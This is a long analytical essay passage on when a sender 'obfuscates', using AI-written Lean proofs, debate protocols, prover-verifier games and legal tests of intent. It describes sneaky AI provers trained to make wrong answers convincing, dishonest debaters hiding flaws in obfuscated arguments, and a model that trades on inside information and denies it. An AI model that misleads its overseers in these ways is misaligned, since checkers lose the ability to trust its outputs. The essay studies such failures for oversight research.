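Human readers may prefer more text. Sernau's team made its readable edition four times as long as its compact one, though both prove the same theorems. On a smaller scale, the named claim a ≤ c in the proof that a ≤ c + 1 adds two nodes but lets the reader see what the author is about to do. Aryal found that 74 percent of the named claims in mathlib occur only once in the proof that follows, so they can't shorten it. Experienced authors and reviewers evidently keep them for another reason, probably to make the proof easier to follow.

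The figure for OpenAI's library is 82 percent, which isn't very different. But the library contains many more claims, at 1.2 per hundred steps compared with 0.36 in mathlib. Some of these must help a reader too, but Aryal's measure counts them all as waste.

Token counts also don't measure how well names are chosen. Gu and colleagues ignore comments and don't penalise long names, so a proof whose claims are named "h17" and "h18" scores no worse than one whose claims are named "upper bound" and "lower bound". Aryal trained a simple language model on mathlib and tested how well it predicted mathlib and OpenAI's library. OpenAI's code was harder to predict, at 7.00 bits per token against 5.15 for mathlib, and names accounted for three quarters of the difference. Readers used to mathlib would presumably find the unfamiliar names tiring too. But the human research code scored 6.67, so most of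 the difference comes from working outside mathlib's conventions rather than from AI authorship.

To test how much length matters, researchers could give mathematicians either the original or the shortened proof of a PutnamBench problem and ask which step would fail if one assumption were missing. Without such a test, a 57 percent reduction in tokens shows that a shorter presentation was available, but not that it was easier to follow.

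### Simpler proofs that other people find later

The compact edition shows that a far shorter Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis was possible on 20 November, but it is harder to say whether the sender could have found one.

Leng could draw on papers that Heule and colleagues didn't have, but Sernau's team had no such advantage over Alpöge. They started from Alpöge's code and worked with Claude. He had both before anyone else did, but he didn't have several colleagues with a few free days. So if the sender is Alpöge alone, he couldn't have produced the compact edition with a modest amount of effort. If the sender is Anthropic, the company had the people, the model and the proof, and needed only to delay the release by about a week to produce it.

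In October 2026, OpenAI released a refutation, with a Lean proof, of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. They were outside OpenAI and worked from the published version, so OpenAI could probably have obtained a simpler proof by showing the result to a few specialists before releasing it.

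The speed of such discoveries can be misleading, however. Suppose twenty groups each spend three days looking for a simpler proof, and one succeeds. The search appears to have taken three days, but a sender who didn't know which approach would work might have needed up to sixty. On the middle reading of "available", failed attempts count against the budget, so we would need to know how many groups looked as well as how long the successful one took.

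In the Riemann case, around a hundred volunteers were working on the code, and none produced a shorter version that compiled. The evidence that one was possible came from a rewrite by Sernau, an employee of Anthropic, the sender's own company. Anthropic would have been harder to accuse of obfuscation if he had not published it, so a company worried about such accusations might well discourage employees from publishing improvements.

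Sometimes the sender could have asked an AI for a simpler version to find out whether one was possible. On 18 October, theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of a social network for mathematicians, quoted a commentator who said that most of OpenAI's October papers were hard to read, even for experts. Lance (presumably Fortnow) had asked Claude for a better-written version of one paper and got it, and the commentator wondered why OpenAI hadn't done the same.

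Requesting a rewrite takes minutes, but checking it can take much longer. According to Xena, only about 45 percent of the 722 papers came with any Lean code. Mathematicians have found a sign error that led to the retraction of three of the others. If an AI model rewrites a paper without Lean code, a specialist has to check that the new version is still correct. Sernau's team could test every change to the Riemann proof by compiling it.

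## AI arguments written for weaker checkers

Most work that people give to AI systems has no automatic checker like Lean. If a model reviews the research on a drug, a person has to decide whether to accept its conclusion, and that person may have much less knowledge to draw on than the model.

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate as a way to help weaker checkers. Two AI systems of similar ability argue about an answer in front of a human judge. One defends the answer, and the other attacks the part that looks weakest. The defender splits that part into smaller claims, the attacker picks one, and they repeat this until the judge can settle the last claim directly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a large change to a program. The attacker claims that one function returns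 a wrong value, and the defender cites a library's documentation. The attacker replies that the company runs a different version of the library, so the judge only has to look up the version.

If this worked, a dishonest debater would gain little from a hard-to-read argument, because the opponent would lead the judge to the flaw. But the original proof that it works assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the flaw.

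### Flaws that neither debater can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people about physics questions. A dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, even though both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong.

They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick test shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal any factors, and nobody knows how to find them in a reasonable time. The honest debater presents the test and a proof that it is reliable. The dishonest debater says that the number has no factor below some value X and none above it, so it must be prime. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which one. If she could always tell, she could keep halving the range and find a factor after about a thousand answers.

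Suppose that a long argument has a million steps and one of them is wrong. A judge who checks 1,000 steps at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the mistake. If she misses it, every step she checks is correct, just as in a sound argument. The debaters' statements don't help her either, because the honest debater says that the flawed argument must contain a mistake but can't say where, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument.

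Barnes and Christiano think debate could handle RSA-2048 itself, because the honest debater could explain that testing for primes is much easier than factoring, so a mistake in her proof would probably have come to light, while a mistake in her opponent's argument could easily stay hidden. They found no such difference in the physics debates, where honest arguments could also be long and fragile. They partly mapped out two honest arguments and found around 30 steps in less than half of each. The judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident about a step to side with the honest debater. A judge who is 99 percent sure of each of 60 steps, and whose doubts are independent, can be only 55 percent sure that all the steps hold.

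An honest debater may have no shorter argument to offer. As Barnes and Christiano point out, experts can often be 90 percent sure of something without being able to write down an argument that a layperson could check step by step. For example, a mechanic may hear at once that a wheel bearing is failing, because she has heard hundreds of failing ones. Her reason is short, but a customer without that experience can't check it, so to convince him she would have to describe the sound, rule out every other part that makes a similar noise, and justify each of these claims.

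According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, when an AI system has learned an efficient rule of thumb from its training data, the version of its argument that people can judge might be about as long as that data, which is far too long for the system to write out. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) suggests that AI's advantage over people probably comes less from computation than from learning facts that people haven't learned. If so, such cases could be common.

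### Why the test stalls

The mechanic has no easier version for this customer, so her presentation gap is zero. The dishonest debater's gap is also zero. He could make his argument much easier to judge by marking the false step, but he doesn't know which step is false, and finding out would take more work than any reasonable limit allows. The test applies only to true messages, and his argument is false, but the judge can't exclude it on those grounds because she doesn't yet know whether it is true.

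The casino could have revealed its secret seed and the bank its list of bad loans, but the dishonest debater has no hidden information to reveal, so even court-ordered disclosure wouldn't help.

The dishonest debater did choose, though, to split a question that a quick test can answer into questions that he can't answer himself. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes one way the judge could try to expose this. The opponent multiplies two secret primes and asks a fresh copy of the dishonest debater whether the product has any factors in a certain range. If the copy wrongly says no, the opponent can prove the error by showing the primes. But for some kinds of problems, making up an example with a known answer is as hard as solving one. A debater might also recognise the planted question and answer "I don't know".

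Another protocol, doubly-efficient debate, makes the first debater write out the whole argument in steps that people can judge. The opponent then points to one wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. This prevents the first debater from hiding a flaw in questions that nobody can answer, but it doesn't work when the full argument is too long to write.

### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

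Brown-Cohen and Irving proposed a different approach in June 2025 and revised it with colleagues in July 2026. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, only has to estimate how likely each smaller claim is to be true, rather than find a false one. The prover then picks an estimate to challenge as too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the final claim.

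Suppose the estimate for the last claim is p and the prover says it is too low. The prover gains 1 − p if the claim is true and loses p if it is false. Earlier rounds work similarly, but the prover's gain or loss is smaller and depends on whether the estimator's new estimates fit its previous ones. The prover also gets a small reward at the start if its answer agrees with the estimator's.

Now suppose that a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each part a probability of 90 percent and adds that exactly one of them is false. If the prover picks a part and says that the estimate is too low, its average gain is

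0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

The prover also gains nothing on average by saying that the estimate is too high. It could gain only if it knew something about where the flaw is.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results. In both, d is the number of rounds, and ρ measures how sensitive the prover's arguments may be to small errors.

- An honest prover that can answer every smaller claim, and whose arguments are stable, earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, however powerful the estimator is.
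- For every prover, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average earnings to s/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η, where s is the share of questions that the prover answers correctly and η is a margin that the estimator can reduce with more computation.

With ρ = 4 and d = 3, a prover that is always right can earn at least 1/256. One that is right 80 percent of the time earns at most 0.8/256 plus the margin η. Being always right therefore earns more if η is below 0.2/256, or about 0.0008. The estimator's computation also grows with 2³𐞥, where q is the number of parts in each split. This factor is 64 for two parts but about a billion for ten, so the prover has to split claims into very few parts.

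The stability condition limits how much small errors in the parts can affect the whole. If each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. Suppose the prover argues that a drug works because 400 of 600 studies found that it does. The majority disappears only if at least 100 of those 400 studies, or a quarter, are wrong. A 25 percent chance of error in each favourable study can therefore overturn the conclusion every time, so ρ = 4. For a proof that needs all of its 100 steps, a one percent chance of error in each step can be enough, because exactly one step could be wrong each time, so ρ = 100.

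Without stability, an honest prover may be unable to win. Suppose its 100-step proof is correct, but a dishonest estimator gives each step a 99 percent chance of being true and claims that exactly one is false. The estimator rejects a true conclusion, yet each estimate is off by only one percentage point, so the prover gains very little by challenging any single step.

If the proof did contain one false step that nobody could find, an honest estimator would give the same estimates, and the prover would gain nothing by challenging them. Safety therefore doesn't depend on stability. The protocol can't tell the two proofs apart any better than Barnes and Christiano's judge could, so it rejects both. An honest prover then needs just one other argument for the same conclusion, provided it is stable.

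### How much this settles

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), sets out how debate could help show that an advanced AI system is safe. The plan needs a "solution to obfuscated arguments", so it matters whether prover-estimator debate provides one.

When Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) summarised their work in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes praised the mathematics but didn't think it should be a "substantial update" about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She had always assumed that a judge could stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and that the difficulty was accepting the honest ones. She didn't think the protocol solved the examples from 2020, and she noted that the stability condition excludes every argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs all its steps.

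Brown-Cohen and Irving acknowledge that they haven't shown that most questions have stable arguments. They expect stable arguments where many independent pieces of evidence support a claim, but a judge may not be able to tell whether the evidence is independent. For mathematical claims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply Lean proofs instead. Their 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem caused by how they had defined stability.

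In the discussion with Barnes and others, Irving named a further limit, that the estimator needs all the knowledge the prover has. This is plausible if both are copies of the same model and the estimator has access to the same information as the prover. A stronger prover may be able to use arguments that the estimator can't defend against.

It is also unclear whether real models would learn to debate in this way. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small language models in both roles on questions about long texts. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent, and the prover hardly changed its behaviour. In a sample debate, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the larger ones. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn. But they also list small models, short debates and unreliable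 verdicts from the AI judge as limitations, so it seems too early to rule out these simpler explanations. They don't consider their results a refutation of the protocol, and they didn't test obfuscated arguments.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the protocol and strengthens its guarantee. The first debater splits a claim into parts and states which are true. The second debater calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those parts, and wins immediately if the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit ρ. Otherwise, the second debater picks one part at random for the next round, using probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument. The second debater doesn't need to know which parts are false.

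In the earlier example of 600 drug studies, if the first debater says that 400 are favourable but there is no majority, at least 100 of those 400 claims are false. Checking one of them at random then has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a false claim. If the debater claims only 301, a single false claim may be enough to change the result, and the chance of finding it falls to 1 in 301.

With three rounds and ρ = 4, each debate catches a false answer with probability at least 1/64, so about 290 repetitions catch it with 99 percent probability. If each split has 600 parts, checking everything would mean judging 216 million claims. The debate guarantee holds for every question, whereas the earlier result holds only on average.

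Li and colleagues also prove that a checker can't do much better than this. If every split in a given argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, reliably determining whether the conclusion is true takes roughly ρᵈ human judgments, at least when the checker can only ask people for verdicts and can't analyse how they reach them. This bound has a similar limitation to the one on the length of resolution proofs of the pigeonhole principle, because a different argument for the same conclusion may be easier to check.

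Suppose an AI system supports its claim that a bridge is safe with a 40-step calculation whose steps are all essential. If the conclusion is false, checking one step at random may have only a 1 in 40 chance of finding the mistake. The system could instead have reported that the bridge passed five independent tests, when passing three is enough to call it safe. If the bridge doesn't meet that standard, at least three of the reported results are false, and checking one at random finds a false result at least 60 percent of the time. The presentation gap between these arguments is large, and a judge who knows that the tests were possible can ask for them.

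### Training a model to write for a weaker one

A model can also learn to write solutions that a weaker model can check, without an opponent to point out flaws. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. The prover was a large language model, and the verifier was a small one trained with about a thousandth of the computing power.

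The researchers trained the prover in two roles. They rewarded it for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with incorrect solutions in the sneaky role. Between rounds, they trained the verifier on the prover's solutions, so a trick that had worked once was less likely to work again.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging solutions from a model trained only to get the right answer as when judging less optimised ones. Training with a verifier kept the solutions easy to judge but improved accuracy only half as much, a loss known as the legibility tax.

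In one of OpenAI's examples, Aliya is three years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The problem is to find the father's age. Before the training, the model solved this in two short calculations. After five rounds, it stated what it was about to calculate, repeated each fact from the question and then did the calculation. The new solution was longer, but a reader could check it without looking back at the question.

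The small verifier was a stand-in for a person, and seems to have been a good one. During training, people became better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones, which surprised the researchers. Weak models don't always respond as people do, though, as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) shows. Training against a small model might therefore miss something that matters to human readers.

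The verifier also gets only one solution at a time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews experiments in which judges heard from a single adviser, who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. These judges were less accurate than judges who heard a debate. When the adviser was human, many of the judges' errors occurred because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

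Kirchner and colleagues wanted people to be able to check whether a solution is correct, regardless of how the model found it, so the only content here is that the answer is right.

A sender could cite the legibility tax as an excuse for an unclear explanation. Suppose a company's best model gets a question right but explains it badly, while its more legible model gets the question wrong. The legible solution is not a simpler version of the best model's solution, because it gives a different answer.

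### A translator for finished solutions

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, divided the work between two models. They first trained a solver only to get the right answer. They then trained a translator to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a small verifier could check them, without changing the final answer. As in the earlier game, a sneaky version of the translator tried to make wrong answers convincing.

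The table shows how often each system gave the right answer to 1,024 school mathematics problems.

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to be both correct and checkable | 22.3% |

With the translator, the solver lost about one correct answer out of 1,024. But the legibility tax is probably smaller than the 22.3 percent implies. Kim and Lee put the corresponding figures in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment at about 60 percent with the tax and 80 percent without it. Kim and Lee also used different models and training methods, and their single model had to write a checkable solution without first working out the problem, which they suggest could be another main cause of its low accuracy.

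It is less clear that the translations were easier to check, because Kim and Lee didn't test them on people. They observed that the solutions generally became shorter and more structured, but one of their examples lost a step needed to check the answer. The problem was to find the total number of books a library lent if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. The solver calculated 3 × 42 = 126 and then 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds of training, the translator kept the first calculation, left out the addition and gave the answer as 168. The sneaky translator showed the same steps and gave the answer as 126.

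Every step in both solutions is correct, so a reader who checks only the steps can't tell which answer is right. She has to notice that the question asks for a total and do the addition herself. Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" whenever it has the same final answer as the original, so this one counts.

They also prove that in an ideal version of the game, the translator ends up both faithful and checkable. But the proof assumes that a perfect verifier is available, one that accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one. Such a verifier could ignore the working and look only at the answer, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the working will help a reader who can't already recognise the right answer.

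### Who should run the translator?

If a translator like this also works for human readers, a sender can no longer use the legibility tax as an excuse. It can keep its most accurate model and produce an easier version of each answer with little extra computation, within even a small compute budget.

Some answers will still be hard to check even with a translator. If a model recognises an answer the way the mechanic recognises a failing bearing, its working may contain nothing a translator could turn into a short argument for a layperson. If a calculation needs all of its 40 steps, clearer wording makes each step quicker to check, but a mistake in any step can still make the answer wrong. A translator can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Kim and Lee's training discouraged this, but it required knowing the correct answers.

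The receiver could run the translator herself, just as an investor can ask a language model to summarise a company report. Suppose a solution takes ten minutes to check in its original form and three after translation, and the translation takes ten seconds. If the sender doesn't provide the easier version, she loses seven minutes without a translator but only ten seconds with one. Widespread access to translators could therefore shrink the presentation gap even if senders don't change what they write.

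That works for a mathematical solution, which she can check without the original, but less well for a contract or a water bill, where the original determines what she owes. If her translator leaves out a condition, she bears the loss, so she may need to compare the translation with the original. A sender that publishes the translation itself can take responsibility for it, and needs to check it only once for all its readers.

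The sender may also have intermediate steps that the receiver never sees. If it sends only the number 168, the receiver's translator has to solve the problem again. But the receiver can't tell what instructions the sender gave its own translator, and in Kim and Lee's experiment the faithful and sneaky translators started from the same model.

It is probably best for the sender to provide both the translation and the original working, so the receiver can run her own translator and compare the results. If one version of the library problem ends with 168 and the other with 126, she at least knows to check the last step.

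## Whether the sender must have meant to obscure

A reader usually can't tell whether the sender of a confusing document was careless or sly. Suppose three water companies all send households the letter described at the beginning, which takes 40 minutes to understand when a table would take 12. This time, a line on the third page says that large families can apply for a £40 rebate. Each company could have thought of the table and drawn it up within the two-hour budget.

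- The careless company never looked for a clearer version.
- The lazy company had the table on file and didn't bother to finish it for printing.
- The scheming company had the table too, and withheld it so that fewer families would apply.

The presentation gap is therefore the same for all three, and large enough to count. Whether all three obfuscated depends on what else the test requires.

| Form of the test | Requirement besides a large gap | Careless | Lazy | Scheming |
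|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mental state | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Knowledge | The sender knew of a version that was easier by more than the threshold | No | Yes | Yes |
| Purpose | The sender also chose the harder version so that readers would miss something | No | No | Yes |

The no-mental-state form ignores what the sender noticed or wanted, but even it depends on what the sender knew how to write. The knowledge form counts only versions the sender had already thought of, which is the most lenient reading of "available". Every form requires a gap, so a company that tried to confuse people but accidentally wrote a clear letter has not obfuscated under any of them.

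### Judging the text alone

Two philosophers disagreed about a similar question, what makes something bullshit. Frankfurt (1988) argues in *On bullshit* that it depends on the speaker's state of mind. A bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, and hides this from his listeners. Cohen replies in *Deeper into Bullshit* that this describes only one kind. The kind he finds in academic writing can come from honest people, such as a student who reads nonsense, believes it and repeats it.

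Cohen calls a text's obscurity "unclarifiable unclarity" when nobody can make the text clear, because any clear rewrite would no longer be recognisable as a version of what the author wrote. His check is to add or remove a "not". If the text is just as plausible afterwards, it is unclear. For example, a reader who finds "history is the movement of its own absence" no more or less plausible than "history is *not* the movement of its own absence" hasn't grasped any claim. The check doesn't catch every unclear text.

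Cohen thinks plenty of philosophers aim at obscurity. He still recommends that critics attack "the product, which is visible, and not the process, which is not", partly to avoid false accusations. For example, he calls one sentence by Étienne Balibar a paradigm of bullshit, but knows Balibar to be an honest thinker. He also quotes Michael Otsuka's explanation of how obscurity can arise by accident. Some academics who want to be profound keep writing unclear sentences because they can only tell that a sentence isn't profound when it's clear.

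The water letter presents a clear truth badly, and the table conveys it better. Cohen's target is a different problem because it has no clear content to convey. No easier version of it exists, so its presentation gap is zero and it passes every form of the test, however annoying it is to read.

Clarifying a text also rebuts the charge of bullshit but supports the charge of obfuscation. Cohen points out that people who want to defend Hegel or Heidegger should try to show that the philosopher's writing makes sense. But if a critic of the water company rewrites its letter clearly in ninety minutes, she has shown that the letter was harder to read than it needed to be.

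The negation check can mix up the two problems if the reader is lost. A householder struggling with page three may find "occupiers of metered premises shall not be eligible" as plausible as the original, while the company's accountant would notice the change immediately. Few people would spot a reversed inequality in 17 million lines of Lean, but the computer would probably reject the proof. The check tests whether a particular reader has understood the text, so critics should try it on well-informed readers before concluding that there is nothing to understand.

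According to Prospect, Frankfurt replied that Cohen refuses to define "clear", and that a text may seem absurd at first because it is original and complex. The presentation gap avoids the first objection because it measures the effort of a specified reader. The second objection is a serious problem for Cohen, because a critic using his test has to show that nobody could ever clarify the text. The water company's accuser needs only one clearer version that the company could have written.

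Cohen's advice to judge the product suits the form that requires no mental state. A family that misses the rebate loses £40 whether the company was careless or scheming, and a regulator can measure how long the letter takes to read without searching anyone's emails. Wagner and Walker's duty to communicate clearly doesn't depend on intent either. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) similarly sorts research on deceptive AI into risk levels by what the research could enable, ignoring the researchers' aims because intent is "unverifiable at scale".

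The survey *AI Deception* (2025) also does not require intention. It counts a system as deceptive if its signals give someone a false belief and lead them to act in ways that benefit the system. This definition is narrower than the no-mental-state form, which doesn't require a false belief or a benefit. It could still cover the careless company, which saves money by accident when families miss the rebate.

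The main objection is that the three companies will behave differently next year. The careless company will probably use the table once somebody suggests it, while the scheming company may look for another way to hide the rebate. A regulator that knows only the size of the gap can't tell which company to watch. "Obfuscating" also sounds like an accusation of dishonesty. The Riemann release, for instance, left a large gap for mathematicians who wanted to follow the argument, but nothing suggests that Alpöge wanted them to miss anything.

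Defenders of the version of the test that requires no particular mental state can accept all this and use the test only to decide whether a document needs rewriting. A regulator can order a clearer letter even if nobody was dishonest.

### Knowing, suspecting and failing to notice

Fairness is one reason to prefer the knowledge form. The lazy company had two versions, knew that one was much easier to understand and sent the other, whereas the careless company made no such choice. Knowledge is also easier to prove than purpose, because a rejected draft may still be on somebody's computer.

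The drawback, as with the lenient reading of "available", is that a company can avoid blame by not looking. For example, a manager who suspects that a designer could cut the reading time by two thirds might tell her not to try.

Criminal law has a partial answer. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal laws, treats someone as knowing a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it is true, unless they actually believe it isn't. The manager who stopped the designer probably meets this standard, but a manager who never thought about layout doesn't.

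The code distinguishes four kinds of fault and also allows some offences that require none. It has no offence of sending confusing letters, but its categories identify positions between the three forms of the test. The table applies these categories to a case where the result is that families miss the rebate.

| Standard | The sender's attitude to this result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | It is the sender's conscious object | The scheming company |
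| Knowledge | The sender is aware that it is practically certain | The lazy company, if trials showed that families overlook the line |
| Recklessness | The sender consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it | The lazy company, if it only suspected this |
| Negligence | The sender should be aware of such a risk | The careless company |
| Absolute liability | Irrelevant | Any of them |

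The code applies these standards separately to the circumstances of an act and to its results. The lazy company knew that the table existed, which is a circumstance, but may only have been reckless about what families would miss, which is a result. The knowledge form of the test covers only the circumstance. A law could require more, such as knowledge that readers would lose money.

Recklessness looks like a good compromise between the knowledge form and the no-mental-state form. It covers a manager who suspected that readers would struggle and carried on, but not one who had no idea. It is also the minimum fault the code requires when a law doesn't specify one. If a sender can escape a recklessness test by never thinking about readers, a negligence test would cover that case.

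Negligence still differs from the no-mental-state form. Under the code, both recklessness and negligence require a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave. A company could therefore miss the table without being negligent, if most reasonable companies would have missed it. The presentation gap depends only on whether the company could have produced the table within the budget, so the two tests can give very different results in an industry where everybody writes badly.

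### Obscuring on purpose

The purpose form needs a definition of what it means to choose a presentation "so that" readers will miss something. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) offer one in *The Reasons that Agents Act* and also apply it to AI systems. On their definition, an agent intended to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

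In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still want the fire, so the loss of the car was a side effect, even though he expected it.

Write π for the agent's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, and π̂ for an alternative policy. The main condition, in a simplified notation, is

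E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π̂, with Y fixed in W]

U is how good things turn out for the agent, and E is the average the agent expects. Y is a set of outcomes that includes the one in question, and W is a set of circumstances that includes the actual ones. "Fixed" means that in the circumstances in W, the outcomes in Y turn out as they would have under π, even though the agent follows π̂. No smaller Y or W may satisfy the condition. This requirement excludes side effects like the loss of Alice's car.

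To apply this when the letter and the table are both true, suppose 1,000 families apply for the rebate after reading the letter and 3,000 would apply after reading the table. The scheming company pays the rebates itself and has the table ready to print. The government fully refunds the lazy company for every rebate, but the company would have to pay a designer £500 to finish the table. A third company pays the rebates itself and would also have to pay the designer, so it has both reasons to prefer the letter.

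| Company | Cost of the letter | Cost of the table | Cost of the table if only 1,000 families applied anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming | £40,000 | £120,000 | £40,000 |
| Lazy | £0 | £500 | £500 |
| Both reasons | £40,000 | £120,500 | £40,500 |

If the scheming company were guaranteed to get only 1,000 applications, the table would be just as good for it as the letter. By Ward and colleagues' definition, it therefore intended to keep applications down. The same guarantee would make no difference to the lazy company, which intended only to save £500. For the company with both reasons, the table would be as good as the letter only if both the low number of applications and the £500 saving were guaranteed, so it intended both.

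The restriction to particular circumstances also matters. A family that never opens its post would have missed the rebate whichever version the company sent, so the scheming company didn't intentionally cause that family's failure to apply.

Ward and other colleagues had proposed a definition of deception in 2023, which Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate and test in two simple games. A sender S deceives a target T about a statement φ if

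1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T believes φ, and φ is false, and
3. S does not believe φ.

T believes φ, in their sense, if T acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false.

In one of the games, an army is usually strong but occasionally weak. A weak army gains 1 point by retreating and 2 by avoiding an attack. The enemy attacks only armies that retreat, so a weak army earns 2 points by defending and 1 by retreating. If the enemy were certain not to attack, the weak army would retreat and earn 3, so when it defends, it intends to prevent an attack. The enemy then acts as though the army were strong, which the army knows is false, so this is deception even though the army never states anything.

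The scheming company's letter meets the same conditions. Here φ is the statement that no rebate exists. A family that overlooks the line on page three acts as if φ were true, and would have applied if it had seen the line. The company knows φ is false and intended the family not to apply. Every sentence in the letter is true, but as Starace and colleagues note, this definition of deception doesn't require lying. In their test, a deceptive game character used misdirection instead of fabrication 95.8 percent of the time, and fact-checking wouldn't detect misdirection.

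However, a company can deliberately obfuscate without deceiving anyone. A patient family that spends 40 minutes on the letter and finds the rebate has no false belief, so the company hasn't deceived it about the rebate. But the company still wasted 28 minutes of the family's time by trying to hide something, which is obfuscation under the purpose form.

People who prefer the purpose form can argue that it fits the ordinary meaning of "obfuscate" and distinguishes a cheat from a bad writer. But under it the lazy company would not count as obfuscating, even though it may have known that 2,000 families would lose £80,000 between them and still preferred to save £500. Ward and colleagues deliberately leave such side-effects out of their definition, which they contrast with the legal idea of indirect intent, where almost certain side-effects are included. In an example they take from Hal Ashton,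 someone who bombs a plane for the insurance money indirectly intends the deaths on board. The lazy company's behaviour is much less serious, but its indifference to a loss 160 times as large as its own saving seems worse than ordinary bad writing.

### What the choice of version says about motive

A sender's choice of an obscure version over a clear one can also be evidence of purpose, whichever form of the test we use. Linguists have studied a similar inference. When people use an unusual or roundabout expression instead of a standard one, listeners look for a reason. One example in Horn's *Economy and Redundancy in a Dualistic Model of Natural Language* is "Black Bart caused the sheriff to die", which suggests that Bart acted less directly than if he had "killed the sheriff". Someone who mentions "my father's wife" probably doesn't mean her own mother.

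Horn, who builds on Grice, writes that a speaker who chooses the more complex expression has "a sufficient reason, but it is not always the same reason". A newspaper reported that there were "four other male spouses" on a course for the partners of diplomats. "Husbands" would have referred to the same men, but the longer phrase kept the focus on the article's subject, diplomats' spouses, who were mostly women.

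The inference is harder to apply to the water letter. Horn's speakers expect listeners to notice the unusual wording, while a company that wants to obscure hopes nobody will. Only people who know about the table, such as a regulator, can wonder why the company didn't use it. The letter may also have been easier to produce, even though it is longer. If the company copied last year's letter, it made no special effort to be obscure.

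Suppose that one company in ten wants families to miss the rebate. If the table takes a little extra work, perhaps 80 percent of these companies send the letter instead, but so do 40 percent of the others. The probability that a company that sent the letter wanted to hide the rebate is then

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 18 percent

Now suppose the table was ready, but the company spent two extra days writing the letter. Perhaps half of the companies with something to hide would do this, but only one percent of the others. The probability that the company has something to hide rises to 85 percent. The extra work is strong evidence because few companies would do it for an innocent reason.

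In *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007, available on FindLaw), the US Supreme Court required this kind of comparison in shareholder suits for securities fraud, calling the inquiry "inherently comparative". The alleged facts must make an intent to deceive at least as convincing as any innocent explanation. If we read this as a probability, 85 percent would be enough and 18 percent wouldn't. The court added that a personal financial motive can weigh heavily, but shareholders don't have to allege one.

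A letter may be obscure for innocent reasons, such as habit, haste, fear of liability or unfamiliarity with the audience. Each explanation predicts something an investigator could check.

| Explanation | What an investigator would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Habit | The company's letters about price cuts are just as hard to read |
| Haste | Its letters are clearer when it has more time |
| Fear of liability | The difficult wording appears where a mistake could lead to a lawsuit |
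| Ignorance of the audience | Its staff find the letter easy, and it changes the letter after complaints |
| Purpose | The difficult passages are the ones that save it money when readers miss them |

None of these is conclusive. For example, a passage about rebates could both cost the company money and be legally risky. Comparing two passages with the same legal risk would help, one about a rebate the company pays for and one about a rebate the government refunds. If both are equally obscure, the company's gain from missed rebates probably isn't the reason for the obscurity.

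Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, proposes much the same comparison for language models. He imagines a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it will trade and deny it, although nothing in it favours misleading anyone. An observer should therefore check whether the system prefers false reports specifically when they protect its gains, as denying a real trade does and admitting to one that never happened does not. In experiments with two families of models, Shkolnikov found that behaviour can look deceptive without the mechanism that researchers had proposed for it. He also found direct evidence that what the recipient knows can affect a model's preference for deceiving.

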